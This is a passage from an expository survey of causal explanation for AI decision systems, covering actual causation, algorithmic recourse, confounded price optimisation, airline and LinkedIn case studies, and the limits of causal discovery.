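An income of $250,000 rather than $200,000 is an actual cause of the approval, because $200,000 would not guarantee the loan by itself. An income of $240,000 would guarantee it, so earning $250,000 rather than $240,000 is not an actual cause. By the same reasoning, savings of $125,000 rather than $40,000 are also an actual cause.

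These comparisons are useful to an applicant considering a new job. With an income of $250,000, the applicant can spend all their savings and still get the loan, while with $200,000 they have to keep more than $5,000. But the comparisons don't show what would reverse the decision, so an actual cause is weaker guidance than a counterfactual explanation.

Comparing a cause with an alternative also prevents some bad advice. Suppose a fire in an office sets off the sprinklers, which put it out. If the sprinklers work, the fire guarantees that the building survives. But having no fire would guarantee the same result even without working sprinklers. This alternative can take the fire's place, so the fire is not an actual cause of the building's survival.

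Beckers also applies the definition to discrimination. In one example, Billy rejects every religious job applicant, Cindy rejects every applicant who isn't religious, and the employer hires only people whom neither of them rejects. A religious applicant would still have been rejected if they weren't religious, so a test that changes only the applicant's religion finds no discrimination. Under Beckers's definition, being religious is an actual cause of the rejection, through Billy. This is a strong argument for the definition, since a fairness test clearly should detect discrimination in this case.

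### When no feature affects another

Many recourse methods assume that no feature affects any other. Beckers proves that, under this assumption, the three kinds of sufficiency are equivalent, and so are counterfactuals that hold all, some or none of the other features fixed. Every part of a sufficient explanation with no redundant parts is then also an actual cause.

If income does not affect savings, leaving savings alone has the same effect as holding them fixed. A method that assumes this cannot produce a warning to the applicant against spending the extra savings from a pay rise, because in its model a pay rise does not increase savings. Even under this assumption, sufficiency and counterfactual dependence differ, because two inputs can each be sufficient for a decision without either being necessary.

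For system-level explanations the assumption is harmless, because typing a new income into the software does not alter the savings field. Mothilal, Tan and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations*, make this assumption when they apply actual causation to predictors. One of their examples has three features, each 0 or 1, and returns yes if

0.4x₁ + 0.1x₂ + 0.1x₃ ≥ 0.5

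When all three features are 1, the total is 0.6. Changing x₁ to 0 changes the answer to no, but changing only x₂ or only x₃ lowers the total to 0.5 and the answer stays yes. x₂ and x₃ are still actual causes, because each would decide the answer if the other were 0.

Mothilal and colleagues also measure necessity and sufficiency by degree. Necessity is how often changing a feature changes the output, and sufficiency is how often the output stays the same when that feature is fixed and the others change. They found that the features LIME and SHAP ranked highest were often neither necessary nor sufficient. On two of three datasets, they could generate more counterfactuals by changing features outside the top three than by changing any of the top three. This may be partly because there are usually more features outside the top three, so the search has more features to change.

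### Causes in a sequence of decisions

Some systems make a series of decisions. A self-driving car, for example, repeatedly chooses a lane and a speed. Engineers often describe such a problem as a Markov decision process, which consists of possible states, available actions, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and a reward for each step. Solving it produces a policy, which assigns an action to every state.

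In *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty* (2022), Nashed, Goldman and colleagues build a structural causal model of the calculation that produces the policy. They then search it for actual causes of a particular action, using an earlier definition by Halpern and Pearl. The causes, all system-level, can be features of the current state, rewards, transition probabilities or the values of future states.

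In one example, a robot crosses a grid towards one of four goals and can stop for repairs. When each repair cost 1 point, only the rewards at goals 1 and 3 were causes of its decision to turn left. When each repair earned 2 points instead, the reward at goal 1 was no longer a cause, because the robot could now collect points by repairing itself repeatedly and would never go to that goal. An engineer who noticed the missing cause would have good reason to check the objective.

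The method is exact only for problems with a limited number of steps, and it has to divide continuous quantities such as rewards into separate levels. The paper offers approximations for other problems.

In another test of the explanations, 189 people in the United States and Canada each watched three short clips of a simulated car on a motorway and ranked seven explanations of what it did. Four came from the causal method, one for each type of cause, and three from older methods that use rules of thumb. For example, one older method's explanation was that the car moved right because it was in the left lane. The causal version added that a collision in the left lane was two seconds away and that the right lane was empty.

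| Place | Explanation |
|---|---|
| Joint first | Causal, current state; causal, future values |
| Third | Older method, current state |
| Joint fourth | Causal, rewards; causal, transition probabilities |
| Sixth | Older method, rewards |
| Seventh | Older method, transition probabilities |

Participants preferred the causal version when both kinds of method cited the same type of information. But they also preferred the older explanation based on the current state to two of the causal ones, so the type of information mattered too. The study measured preferences, not whether the explanations helped people predict what the car would do or decide when to take over, and people may just have liked the more detailed answers.

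### Approval without improvement

The shop's promotion improved sales without changing the order, but advice to loan or job applicants can change the decision without improving the outcome that the predictor forecasts.

*Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)* (König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup, 2022) gives the example of a hospital that uses a predictor to turn away visitors who probably have Covid. The predictor relies on symptoms because infection causes them. A visitor who takes cough drops may get in but is just as infectious as before. Vaccination would lower the actual risk.

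A causal model of the features alone does not prevent this. The method of Karimi and colleagues would correctly work out that cough drops reduce coughing and change the prediction. König and colleagues add the real outcome to the causal model and change the condition that the advice has to meet:

| Method | What it looks for | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest counterfactual | Closest features x′ | The prediction for x′ is favourable |
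| Causal recourse | Cheapest action a | P(favourable prediction given x, do(a)) ≥ target |
| Improvement-focused recourse | Cheapest action a | P(favourable outcome given x, do(a)) ≥ target |

The last method recommends only actions on causes of the outcome, because acting on anything else can't improve the outcome. With the full causal model, the calculation can use everything known about the person. With only the causal diagram, and if there are no hidden confounders, it uses the average effect among people who match the person on the features that the action doesn't affect.

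An improvement is of little use to an applicant if the predictor fails to recognise it. Suppose the predictor's average score after the action equals the true probability of improvement, γ, and the organisation accepts scores above a threshold t. Accepted people score at most 1 and rejected people score at most t. If η is the share accepted, γ can be at most η + (1 − η)t, which gives:

η ≥ (γ − t) / (1 − t)

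With a 95% chance of improvement and a threshold of 0.5, at least 90% will be accepted.

König and colleagues compared the methods on four artificial or partly artificial datasets. In the three where people could easily game the predictor, nearest counterfactuals and causal recourse improved almost nobody's outcome. For aspiring programmers, both methods recommended only changes to their profile on the code-sharing site GitHub, such as adding more commits (recorded changes to code). The new method recommended a degree or work experience. These recommendations demanded more of the applicants, but were more likely to still work when the researchers replaced the predictor with another of similar accuracy.

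The experiments assumed correct causal knowledge, so they show what the method can achieve at its best. Improvement-focused advice can also hide the reason for a rejection, which the person may need to know. For example, someone rejected because of their country of origin would not learn this from a recommendation to get vaccinated. König and colleagues suggest also showing explanations that help people contest the decision, such as "your predicted risk would have been lower if you came from elsewhere".

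### When many people follow the advice

Advice that works for one person may stop working once many people follow it. If thousands of applicants inflate their GitHub profiles, a company that retrains its predictor will find that GitHub activity no longer indicates skill, and it may reject the applicants again.

König, Fokkema and colleagues tested this in *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (2025), using data on college students' grades. They assumed a causal diagram and fitted linear equations to the data. After they retrained the predictor on data in which a third of the cases were people who had followed the advice, acceptance among those people fell by nearly 80% for nearest counterfactuals and causal recourse, but did not change for improvement-focused recourse. The researchers had deliberately made effects easier to change than causes, so the size of the drop may not carry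 over to cases where gaming is hard.

They also show that advice to act on a real cause can fail. In an invented example, half of all applicants have a degree, and each applicant has a level of autonomy between 0 and 1. People with a degree are qualified if their autonomy is above 0.45, and people without one are qualified if it is above 0.55. Among people without a degree, you can tell who is qualified from their GitHub activity, but everyone with a degree is active, whether or not they are qualified.

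The predictor accepts people with a degree because 55% of them are qualified. It rejects people with neither a degree nor GitHub activity, all of whom have autonomy of 0.55 or less. If everyone in this rejected group gets a degree, only the roughly 18% with autonomy between 0.45 and 0.55 become qualified, but the whole group now looks the same as the other graduates. If the group makes up 20% of the new training data, the qualified share of graduates falls to about 43%, and the retrained predictor rejects every graduate.

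This failure depends on how the adviser estimates the effect of a degree. An average over the whole population gives a 55% chance of being qualified, which makes the degree look worthwhile. An adviser using abduction would first infer low autonomy from the lack of GitHub activity, and would get the correct figure of 18% for these applicants. If the adviser required a chance of at least 50%, they would not recommend the degree.

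A lender can also plan for people's responses when choosing the predictor. In *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse*, Avasarala, Gupta and colleagues (2026) look for a stable predictor, one that stays the same when the lender retrains it on the behaviour the predictor has encouraged. Their causal model separates tricks to raise a credit score, such as opening dummy credit card accounts, from changes that make borrowers more likely to repay.

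They tested linear predictors on partly artificial loan data and on the records of 30,000 credit card customers in Taiwan. Once borrowers had responded, the stable predictors were more accurate than ordinary ones, and their advantage grew as the responses became stronger. On the loan data, repeated full retraining failed to settle on a stable predictor when responses were strong, but making small adjustments brought steady progress. The repayment scores for the Taiwanese customers came from a logistic regression, and their responses to the advice came from the causal model, so the test doesn't show whether real borrowers would have repaid more often.

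## When the recommended action changes the outcome

Rain falls on a delivery round whichever route the planner picks. A predictor can therefore learn to forecast rain from correlations alone, because the optimiser can use the same forecast to judge every route. A price is different because it affects how many people buy. To choose one, the optimiser needs a demand forecast for each price it could set:

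rain: E[Y | context]
demand: E[Y | context, do(price = p)]

Only the demand forecast requires a causal predictor. The shop that ordered by the pallet didn't need one, because ordering more stock didn't make customers want more. A correlational explanation of a rain forecast can mislead a reader about the weather, but it doesn't make the route worse.

Whether a decision changes an outcome can depend on its scale, as with the battery in California. *A Review of Causal Decision Making* (Ge, Cai and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a private investor, whose trades hardly move share prices. The investor can therefore use past prices to work out what a different purchase would have earned. Similarly, one firm's vans barely affect traffic, but a navigation app can cause a jam by sending half a city's drivers down the same street.

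### Prices that follow the season

In this invented example, a beach shop charging p dollars per hat sells 160 − 5p hats a week in the high season and 100 − 5p in the low season. The owner has always charged $12 in the high season, selling 100 hats a week, and $8 in the low season, selling 60. For simplicity, the hats cost the shop nothing, so the optimiser maximises revenue.

A predictor that ignores the season fits a straight line through the two points and forecasts sales of −20 + 10p. This line predicts that raising the price by a dollar will sell ten more hats, when in fact it will sell five fewer. The season is a confounder because it raises both the owner's price and the demand. The optimiser then maximises p × (−20 + 10p), which keeps growing as the price rises, so it picks the highest price allowed, say $20.

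| Season | Price | Hats sold | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | $12, the old price | 100 | $1,200 |
| High | $20, ignoring the season | 60 | $1,200 |
| High | $16, the best price | 80 | $1,280 |
| Low | $8, the old price | 60 | $480 |
| Low | $20, ignoring the season | 0 | $0 |
| Low | $10, the best price | 50 | $500 |

At $20 the pipeline forecasts sales of 180 hats and revenue of $3,600 in either season.

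Adding the season as a feature would not be enough. The owner never changed the price within a season, so a formula that forecasts 100 hats in the high season and 60 in the low season, whatever the price, also fits every record. With that formula, the optimiser would again choose $20. To learn that each $1 increase loses five sales, the predictor needs records from the same season with different prices, such as a high-season week at $13 with 95 sales. The owner could create such records by varying the price at random for a few weeks.

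### How the two pipelines would explain their prices

In the pipeline that ignores the season, each extra dollar on the price adds ten sales to the forecast, and only the $20 limit stops the price from going higher. A sensitivity analysis would put the value of raising the limit to $21 at another $390 a week. These explanations describe the software correctly but are wrong about how customers would respond. At $21, high-season revenue would fall by $45.

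A pipeline with the true demand equations would set a price of $16 in the high season. Raising the price by another dollar would earn $1 more on each of the 80 hats sold but lose about five sales worth $16 each, so the gain and the loss are both about $80. The pipeline's explanation could also include that the price would have been $10 in the low season and that the $20 limit made no difference. This explanation describes how both the software and the customers behave.

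Some confounded forecasts are obviously wrong, such as one in which raising prices attracts customers, but others look reasonable. *The Power and Limits of Predictive Approaches to Observational-Data-Driven Optimization* (Bertsimas and Kallus, 2016) simulates a product whose true average demand at price p is 18.75 − p². The best price is 2.5, which earns an average profit of 31.25. Past prices depended on a hidden factor that also affected demand, so the best possible forecast from price alone is about 22.1 − 0.39p². This curve slopes downwards, as a demand curve should, but not steeply enough. An optimiser that uses it sets the price at 4.33, where true average demand and profit are both zero.

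### Two demand models for a hoodie

Bertsimas and Kallus call a method a "predictive approach" if it assumes that setting a price will produce the average demand observed at that price. They show that ordinary sales records aren't enough to tell whether this assumption is safe.

In one example, a university shop buys hoodies for $19 and sells them for either $20 or $28. Two consultants, Alice and Bob, build different demand models from the same records, and both models match the records exactly.

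| | Daily sales at $20 | Daily sales at $28 | Daily profit at $20 | Daily profit at $28 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 1.11 | 0.11 | $1.11 | $1.00 |
| Bob | 1.07 | 0.15 | $1.07 | $1.36 |

Alice uses the recorded averages to recommend $20, which would be right if the shop had set its prices at random. Bob's model is right if demand is higher on the two days a month with a major home game, and the shop charged $20 on five out of six of those days. The records for $20 would then include too many game days, making the low price look better than it is. The two models differ by only about 0.04 hoodies a day at each price, but if Bob is right, following Alice's advice loses 22% of the profit.

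Alice's data satisfy the standard textbook conditions for linear regression, including errors that average zero at every price, so checking the regression more carefully would not help her. The errors can average zero even when the prices are confounded, because the regression measures them from the average sales recorded at each price rather than from the true demand curve.

### Limits on the loss

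A wrong forecast doesn't always lead to a bad price. Bertsimas and Kallus prove limits on how much profit a predictive approach can lose when the true average demand falls in a straight line as the price rises. Let γ be the largest gap between the forecast and the true demand curve, as a share of the market's size, which is the highest average demand at any allowed price. Then:

profit at the chosen price / best possible profit ≥ 1 − 4γ − 4γ^(3/2) − γ²

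If the forecast is never wrong by more than 1% of the market's size, the shop earns at least 96% of the best possible profit. With errors of up to 5%, it earns at least 75%, and above about 17% the formula gives no guarantee. If the beach shop has equally many weeks in each season, its average demand is 130 − 5p. The line that leaves out the season is then wrong by 30 hats at both old prices, or 23% of the market's size, so the formula doesn't guarantee the shop any of the best possible profit.

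The practical difficulty is that nobody can calculate γ from sales records. Another of their results avoids it by assuming that past prices tended to be low when demand was high for other reasons, as happens when a shop combines discounts with advertising. If prices and these other influences on demand also follow a joint normal distribution, then:

profit at the chosen price / best possible profit ≥ 1 − (average past sales / market size)²

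If average sales were half the market's size, the shop earns at least 75% of the maximum possible profit, however large the confounding error. A company still has to estimate the market's size and decide whether the assumption about past prices is reasonable. That assumption fails for the beach shop, which charged more when demand was high, and probably for many airlines and hotels too.

### Interest rates on car loans

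Bertsimas and Kallus developed a statistical test to find out how often the problem matters in practice, and applied it to records from an online car lender. Each record includes the interest rate the lender offered and whether the applicant accepted it. An earlier study by Besbes, Phillips and Zeevi had used the data to choose rates for groups of customers, without adjusting for how the lender had chosen its offers.

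The test requires recorded variables that account for everything that influenced both the lender's offer and the applicant's response. The variables used were the credit score, the loan amount and length, whether the car was new or used, and any refinancing. The test estimates the profit at each rate by averaging over these variables, as the drug example averaged over resistance. It then checks whether the gap in profit between the best rate and the proposed one is larger than chance would explain.

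They compared three methods on 16 groups of customers.

| Method | Groups in which the test detected lost profit |
|---|---|
| Flexible curve, using only the rate | 13 |
| Logistic regression, using only the rate | 9 |
| Logistic regression, adjusted for how the lender chose rates | 2 |

The adjusted method estimates how likely the lender was to offer each applicant a given rate, then uses that likelihood when predicting whether the applicant will accept. Across all groups, it recovers an estimated 70% of the profit lost by the flexible curve and 36% of the profit lost by the ordinary logistic regression.

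The results suggest that ignoring confounding is often costly but sometimes harmless. They don't show what would have happened with real customers, because nobody offered the new rates. The test and the adjusted method also rely on the same list of variables. According to the dataset's description, the lender used "credit information and other criteria". If the lender didn't record some of those criteria, the test and the method could be wrong in the same way. When the test detects no loss, the group may just be too small to reveal one.

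### Good decisions from wrong effect sizes

Fernández-Loría and Provost (2021), in *Causal Decision Making and Causal Effect Estimation Are Not the Same*, argue that good decisions require ranking the available actions correctly, not estimating their effects accurately. The reasoning is the same as for decision regions. If a firm sends an offer whenever it would raise a customer's probability of buying by at least one percentage point, estimating the increase at nine points when it is really three doesn't change the decision.

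They also argue that confounded data can lead to better decisions than experimental data. Experiments are expensive, so they are often small, and their estimates vary a lot by chance. Suppose the true effect is again three points. An unbiased estimate with a standard error of three points falls below the one-point threshold about a quarter of the time, and the firm then wrongly withholds the offer. A confounded estimate from a much larger dataset might average five points with a standard error of one, and would almost never fall below the threshold. But if confounding lowered the average to zero, more data would make the firm more likely to withhold the offer wrongly.

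They illustrate the argument with data from the advertising company Criteo, which showed ads to a random 85% of about 14 million users. They trained one decision tree to estimate how much the ad raised each user's chance of making a purchase or similar response. They trained a second, using only the users who saw no ad, to predict who would respond without one. For any number of ads, choosing users with the second tree produced at least as many responses as choosing them with the first, even though the first had more than six times as much training data. The ad had its largest effects on people who were already likely to respond, and predicting who would respond was easier than estimating the effect.

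This result comes from one dataset and one pair of simple models. Fernández-Loría and Provost say the shortcut is likely to work when outcomes and effects are correlated, outcomes are easier to predict than effects, and the software uses the predictions only to rank people. They note that it has performed poorly in customer retention, where contacting some customers makes them more likely to leave.

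In the beach shop example, confounding reverses the ranking, since the forecast ranks $20 first in both seasons. An optimiser also often needs more than a ranking of individual options. Suppose a firm has $100 to spend on offers. An offer to customer A costs $100 and would produce 5 extra sales, while offers to B and C cost $50 each and would produce 3 each. The best choice is B and C, which gives 6 extra sales. If the predictor overestimates the effect on A as 10 sales, it still ranks the three customers correctly, but the optimiser chooses A.

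A good track record does not justify quoting the predictor's effect sizes in an explanation. "We sent this offer because it raises the chance of a purchase by nine points" could be false even if sending the offer was right. A safer explanation would be that the software's estimate was above the threshold for sending an offer. The score from Criteo's ordinary tree predicts whether someone will respond without the ad, not how much the ad will change their response, so a feature attribution would show the reasons for that prediction. A marketing manager could easily mistake these for reasons why the ad works. Fernández-Loría and Provost themselves consider effect estimates important for evaluating decisions, especially when people are concerned about how and why the decisions were made.

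### A hidden common cause in the costs

Confounding can also affect the numbers an optimiser takes as given. *Can Linear Programs Have Adversarial Examples?* (Zečević, Dhami and Kersting, 2021) describes a linear program that matches people with vaccination places. The program's cost vector lists how much each possible match counts in the objective. The modeller sets it using data on each person's health and vaccine priority, aiming to favour people with poor health and high priority. But wealth, which is missing from the data, affects both health and priority in this example.

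Suppose wealthier people have more check-ups, so doctors record more of their illnesses, which adds 2 points to their priority scores. A poorer person whose true need is 7 scores 7, and a wealthier person whose true need is 6 scores 8. If only one place is left, the optimiser gives it to the wealthier person, even though the poorer person needs it more.

The software's explanation would be that this person had the higher score. A counterfactual explanation would add that the other person needed a score above 8. Both explanations are correct at the system level, but neither mentions wealth. The program has no wealth field, so an auditor couldn't find the problem by changing that input and rerunning the program.

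With artificial data, Zečević and colleagues show that two allocations can score almost equally well on the program's objective even though one gives many more places to wealthy people. A small error in the costs can therefore greatly change who benefits while barely changing the objective value. They also prove a general result linking this problem to hidden confounders. The proof assumes that a small change in the costs leads the solver to a different solution, and its reasoning seems to apply to any unrecorded attribute, not just a common cause. The result is therefore better read as a warning about near-ties than as a special property of confounding. They later published the work as *Structural causal models reveal confounder bias in linear program modelling* (2024), a title that better describes the practical problem.

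Recording wealth would let the modeller compare the people who receive places with everyone who is eligible. Correcting the scores is harder, because the modeller would first have to estimate how much of each score is due to wealth.

### Airline upgrades

Some pipelines estimate the effects of each possible action before optimising. *Counterfactual Optimal Action Trees (COAT)* (Drissi, Ettl and colleagues, 2026) describes one that IBM Research built to set seat upgrade prices for a large airline. The paper warns that an ordinary model's predictions might imply that higher prices increase demand, because airlines charge more when they expect more buyers.

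The first stage estimates the probability that a customer would buy the upgrade at each of 10 to 25 prices. It uses a doubly robust estimator, which combines two models. One predicts purchases from the price and the booking details, and the other predicts which price the airline would have offered for that booking. With enough data, the estimate is reliable if either model is correct. The method still assumes that the records include everything that influenced both the price and the purchase, and that each price had some chance of being offered in each situation.

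The second stage chooses a set of pricing rules, up to 50 for each market, that together give the highest expected revenue. One example is to charge $650 for a first-class upgrade between two particular airports if the customer books within seven days of a weekday flight that leaves before 11 a.m. Every booking in the training data must match exactly one rule. There are too many possible rules to list, so the optimiser starts with a few and adds others only if they could improve the result. It can also enforce business requirements, such as higher prices closer to departure.

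The causal estimates depend partly on human judgement. In markets where prices had rarely changed, the models sometimes still predicted that demand would rise with price. The team adjusted those demand curves to fit ranges that the airline's analysts considered plausible. For prices the airline had never charged, the team used only the model of purchases, without the protection of a second model.

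The airline tested the system for 17 weeks in 2023, using the new prices in 12 markets. The researchers compared each market with a weighted mix of others that had followed a similar path before the test. Drissi and colleagues, all at IBM Research, report that upgrade revenue per booking was 6.9% higher than in the comparison markets (p = 0.032). The airline expects the system to bring in an extra $50 million to $150 million a year from its domestic markets and has kept using it.

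The headline gain of 6.9% in revenue per booking is less certain than it appears. The reported averages are 0.5% for the first 6 weeks and 8.9% for the other 11, which would give about 5.9% overall if every week counted equally. The paper also reports a "modest decline" of 0.6 in the percentage of customers who upgraded. This is probably in percentage points, because revenue per upgrade rose by 16.4%, so the 6.9% gain implies about 8% fewer upgrades.

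The airline didn't assign markets at random, because it considered a randomised price experiment unfair and legally risky. The test also compared the whole system with the airline's old pricing, which was mostly fixed. It didn't include a version that used an ordinary predictor with the same optimiser, so nobody can tell how much of the gain came from estimating causal effects.

The rules make the system unusually easy to explain, since anyone can look up which rule set a price and which conditions would have led to a different price. But a rule doesn't explain why $650 is a better price than $600. That depends on the estimated demand at each price, so a complete explanation would include those estimates along with the analysts' adjustments.

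### Sales calls at LinkedIn

In *Causal Predictive Optimization and Generation for Business AI*, Zhao, Jena and colleagues (2025) describe a similar system at LinkedIn that helps sales staff decide which business customers to contact. One model predicts a customer's spending if a salesperson contacts them, and another predicts it without contact. The difference, called uplift, is the estimated effect of contact. Using uplift avoids wasting time on customers who would have bought anyway. An optimiser then assigns customers to staff based on uplift, expected changes in product use, renewal dates and how many customers each person can handle.

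The researchers, most of them LinkedIn employees, compared customers in North America, where staff had the system, with similar customers elsewhere. Their main measure was the value of renewals and extra purchases divided by the renewal target. They report a 59.96% improvement (p = 0.0178). Their formula divides the extra change in North America by the change in the other group, so the ratio itself did not necessarily rise by 60%. For example, if it had risen by 5 points elsewhere, it would have risen by 8 points in North America. The estimate assumes that the two groups would have changed by the same amount without the system, which is uncertain because they are in different parts of the world.

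The system's explanations are less causal than its predictions. Software scores how much each feature contributed to the prediction, and a language model turns the scores into a list of reasons. In one example, the text says that a customer is likely to buy more, and that this is "driven by" a rise in product use from 23.5% to 77.9% and by the 125 people the customer hired in a year. The text omits the uplift model's estimate of how much a sales call would help, and the limits on staff time that affected the assignment. Zhao and colleagues report that staff were highly satisfied with the system. But a salesperson who took "driven by" literally might try to increase a customer's product use to sell them more, and the uplift model doesn't estimate whether that would work.

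## Where the causal model comes from and what errors in it do

The world-level answers in earlier sections relied on equations that somebody supplied, such as the shop's equation for demand or the link between salary and savings. Real shops and banks rarely have such equations, which is the main objection to world-level explanations. An analyst can build a causal model from expert knowledge, experiments or patterns in existing data, but each source leaves gaps.

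### Experts and experiments

Experts can often tell which arrows a causal graph can't contain. Zapata Gonzalez, Meyer and Müller (2024), in *Bridging the Gap Between Data-Driven and Theory-Driven Modelling*, used an algorithm to propose a graph for a simulated data centre and then showed it to experts. The edited graph no longer had an arrow from the computers' energy use to the hour of the day. It had a new one from room temperature to energy use, because the computers' fans work harder in a warm room. Experts may know that one thing affects another without knowing how long the effect takes. The algorithm helped here by finding that a new thermostat setting affects the room temperature about two hours later.

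Language models are another possible source of background knowledge. *Realizing LLMs' Causal Potential Requires Science-Grounded, Novel Benchmarks* (2025) argues that even a model that has only memorised scientific facts could supply the arrows between well-studied variables. Most studies also include new variables, and memorised facts don't help with those.

An experiment, such as buying clicks for the shop in randomly chosen weeks, gives stronger evidence about a particular arrow. But experiments can only test what people are able and allowed to change. The airline with the upgrade prices, for example, ruled out a randomised test.

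### Three graphs for the same shop

Without experiments, the analyst has only the records. As the comparison of attribution scores showed, several links between promotions and visits would fit the shop's records. The same is true when the graph includes demand. Three possible accounts are:

- **The owner's schedule drives promotions.** This is the true account, in which a promotion raises both visits and demand.
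- **A busy website drives promotions.** Visits are near 100 in half of all weeks and near 200 in the others. The shop starts a promotion when they pass 150, and the promotion raises demand from 60 to 100 units.
- **High demand drives promotions.** Demand is 60 units in half of all weeks and 100 in the others. The shop learns of high demand from advance orders and announces a promotion, which raises visits.

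Under all three graphs, visits and demand rise and fall together overall, but not among weeks with the same promotion status. Graphs that imply the same independences belong to one Markov equivalence class. More records of the same kind can't distinguish these three.

The records do rule out a fourth graph, in which visits and demand are unrelated but each makes a promotion more likely. The promotion would be a collider in that graph, so visits and demand would not correlate overall.

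In an ordinary week, the shop has 100 visits, runs no promotion, and leaves 40 of the 100 units it ordered unsold. The owner asks what would have sold those 40.

| What drives promotions | Buying 100 clicks | Starting a promotion |
|---|---|---|
| The owner's schedule | Sells none | Sells all 40 |
| A busy website | Sells all 40, by triggering a promotion | Sells all 40 |
| High demand | Sells none | Sells none |

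An owner who wrongly drew the arrow from demand to promotions would conclude that promotions don't increase sales. If the owner then stopped them, the shop would sell 40 fewer units in each week that would have had a promotion. The owner could not have found the mistake in the earlier records.

### Learning a graph from data

Causal discovery algorithms try to recover a graph from data. One family starts by linking every pair of variables, then removes a link if the two variables are independent once certain others are held fixed. It then uses colliders to find the direction of some of the remaining links. Buijsman, in *Causal scientific explanations from Machine Learning*, explains that these methods can at best find the graph's equivalence class, and only if the independence tests are right and there are no hidden common causes. They also assume faithfulness, which can't be tested from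 the data: no two effects happen to cancel out and make related variables look independent.

Other algorithms return a single graph by assuming more about the equations or by choosing the graph that scores best on some measure of fit. Buijsman describes a neural-network method that gave different graphs for the same data. In 100 runs, it found one true arrow 54 times and reversed it 35 times. It included the same false arrow in 95 runs, so an arrow that appears in most runs may still be false.

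Scores can depend on an arbitrary choice of unit. Reisach, Seiler and Weichwald (2021), in *Beware of the Simulated DAG!*, analyse a common score that adds the variance of the cause to the variance left in the effect once the cause is known, where a lower total is better. As an example, assume that A causes B through the equation B = A + noise, and that A and the noise each have a variance of 1 when A is in centimetres.

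| Unit for A | Score for A → B | Score for B → A | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centimetres | 1 + 1 = 2 | 2 + 0.5 = 2.5 | A → B |
| Millimetres | 100 + 1 = 101 | 2 + 50 = 52 | B → A |

Switching to millimetres multiplies the variance of A by 100 and reverses the arrow, although nothing in the world has changed.

Researchers usually benchmark causal discovery algorithms on simulated data. In a typical simulation, each variable is a function of its causes plus its own noise, so variance tends to grow from causes to effects. Reisach and colleagues measured the share of causal paths that end in a variable with a higher variance than the one they start from. It averaged above 0.94 in their simulations, where 0.5 would be chance. They wrote a deliberately simple method that sorts the variables by variance and fits each one to those before it. It matched two leading algorithms, NOTEARS and GOLEM,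 on the simulated data. When the researchers rescaled every variable to the same variance, the simple method lost its advantage and NOTEARS did far worse.

In a real set of protein measurements, the share was only 0.57. A high score on simulated data is therefore weak evidence that an algorithm will work on a company's records. Rescaling the data doesn't fully fix the benchmarks, because in simulated chains the correlations between neighbouring variables still tend to get stronger towards the end of the chain.

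### What experiments leave open

Even a perfect experiment can't settle every question about what would have happened in a particular case. Suppose a firm sends an offer (X = 1) to randomly chosen customers and records whether each one buys (Y = 1). Let U, a fair coin flip with value 0 or 1, stand for everything else about the customer. Two possible equations for Y are Y = U and Y = X xor U. Under the second, a customer buys if exactly one of X and U is 1.

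| | Y = U | Y = X xor U |
|---|---|---|
| Share who buy without the offer | 50% | 50% |
| Share who buy with the offer | 50% | 50% |
| Would a customer who got no offer and didn't buy have bought with it? | No | Yes |

The offer affects nobody if Y = U, but if Y = X xor U, it persuades half of the customers and puts off the other half. The two equations give the same result for every intervention, so a larger experiment couldn't distinguish them. The abduction step infers U = 0 for this customer in both cases, and the answers differ only because the equations do. Individual advice, such as algorithmic recourse, can therefore depend on an equation that no experiment can confirm.

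The experiment does limit the possible answers. Let p₁ be the share who buy with the offer, p₀ the share who buy without it, and b the share who would buy only with it. Then:

max(0, p₁ − p₀) ≤ b ≤ min(p₁, 1 − p₀)

The lower limit holds because the offer can't raise sales by more than the share of people it persuades. The upper limit holds because everyone it persuades would buy with it and would not buy without it. In the coin example, b could be anything from 0% to 50%. But if 90% buy with the offer and 20% without it, b must be between 70% and 80%, which is precise enough for most purposes. If the firm can also assume that the offer never stops anyone from buying, b is exactly p₁ − p₀.

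An effect is identifiable if analysts can calculate it from their records and a known causal graph alone. Leban, Saarinen and Sun (2026) point out in *CausalDS* that being able to identify an average effect does not guarantee being able to identify the effect on the people who were treated, or the split into direct and indirect effects.

### Causal models extracted from predictors

A company that already has an accurate predictor might hope to extract a causal model from it. Researchers have developed ways to replace a large neural network with a few structural equations that respond to changes in roughly the same way. Buijsman cites a study of Alpaca, a language model with seven billion parameters. Very small causal models matched Alpaca's behaviour in 85% of test cases on one task, which was to say whether a price fell within a given range.

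Buijsman argues that such models are candidate explanations of the world, but usually faulty ones. They describe what the predictor depends on, so they inherit its errors about confounders and colliders. A model extracted from the pneumonia predictor, for example, would represent asthma as lowering the risk of death. Adding the missing variables may help, but an ordinary predictor still contains no information about how its inputs affect one another.

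Buijsman calls the intensive care in that example a confounder, but it is more accurately an intermediate step. The extracted arrow would therefore be correct until the hospital changed its policy. The conclusion about extracted models still holds, because a causal model should help with such policy changes.

Buijsman is more optimistic about models built for causal inference. One such method, double machine learning, predicts both the supposed cause and the outcome from the other variables. It then checks whether the unexplained part of the cause predicts the unexplained part of the outcome. The method needs a causal graph to start from and some unexplained variation in the supposed cause. It would fail for the beach shop because the season fully explains the prices, leaving no variation to compare with sales.

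### Causal features in a data centre

Zapata Gonzalez, Meyer and Müller also tested whether their edited graph improved predictions. They ran the simulation 100 times with different weather and computer loads, trained predictors on one year and tested them on the next. The predictors could use 99 features (11 variables, each at nine hourly delays). The table shows the average error in predicted room temperature during the five hours after a thermostat change, using the best predictor for each set of features.

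| Features | Number | Error (degrees) |
|---|---|---|
| Variables and delays in the causal graph | 6 | 0.43 |
| Same variables, at every delay | 54 | 0.52 |
| Best ordinary selection method | 49 | 0.52 |
| Selection by a random forest | 6 | 0.54 |

The six causal features reduced the error by about 17% and gave the best result in 80 of the 100 runs. Much of the gain seems to come from choosing the right delays, because using the same variables at every delay did no better than the ordinary method. The comparison also favours the causal features because only they received expert corrections. The thermostat had also changed about eight times in the training year, so the test conditions were not entirely new.

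### Automated causal analysis

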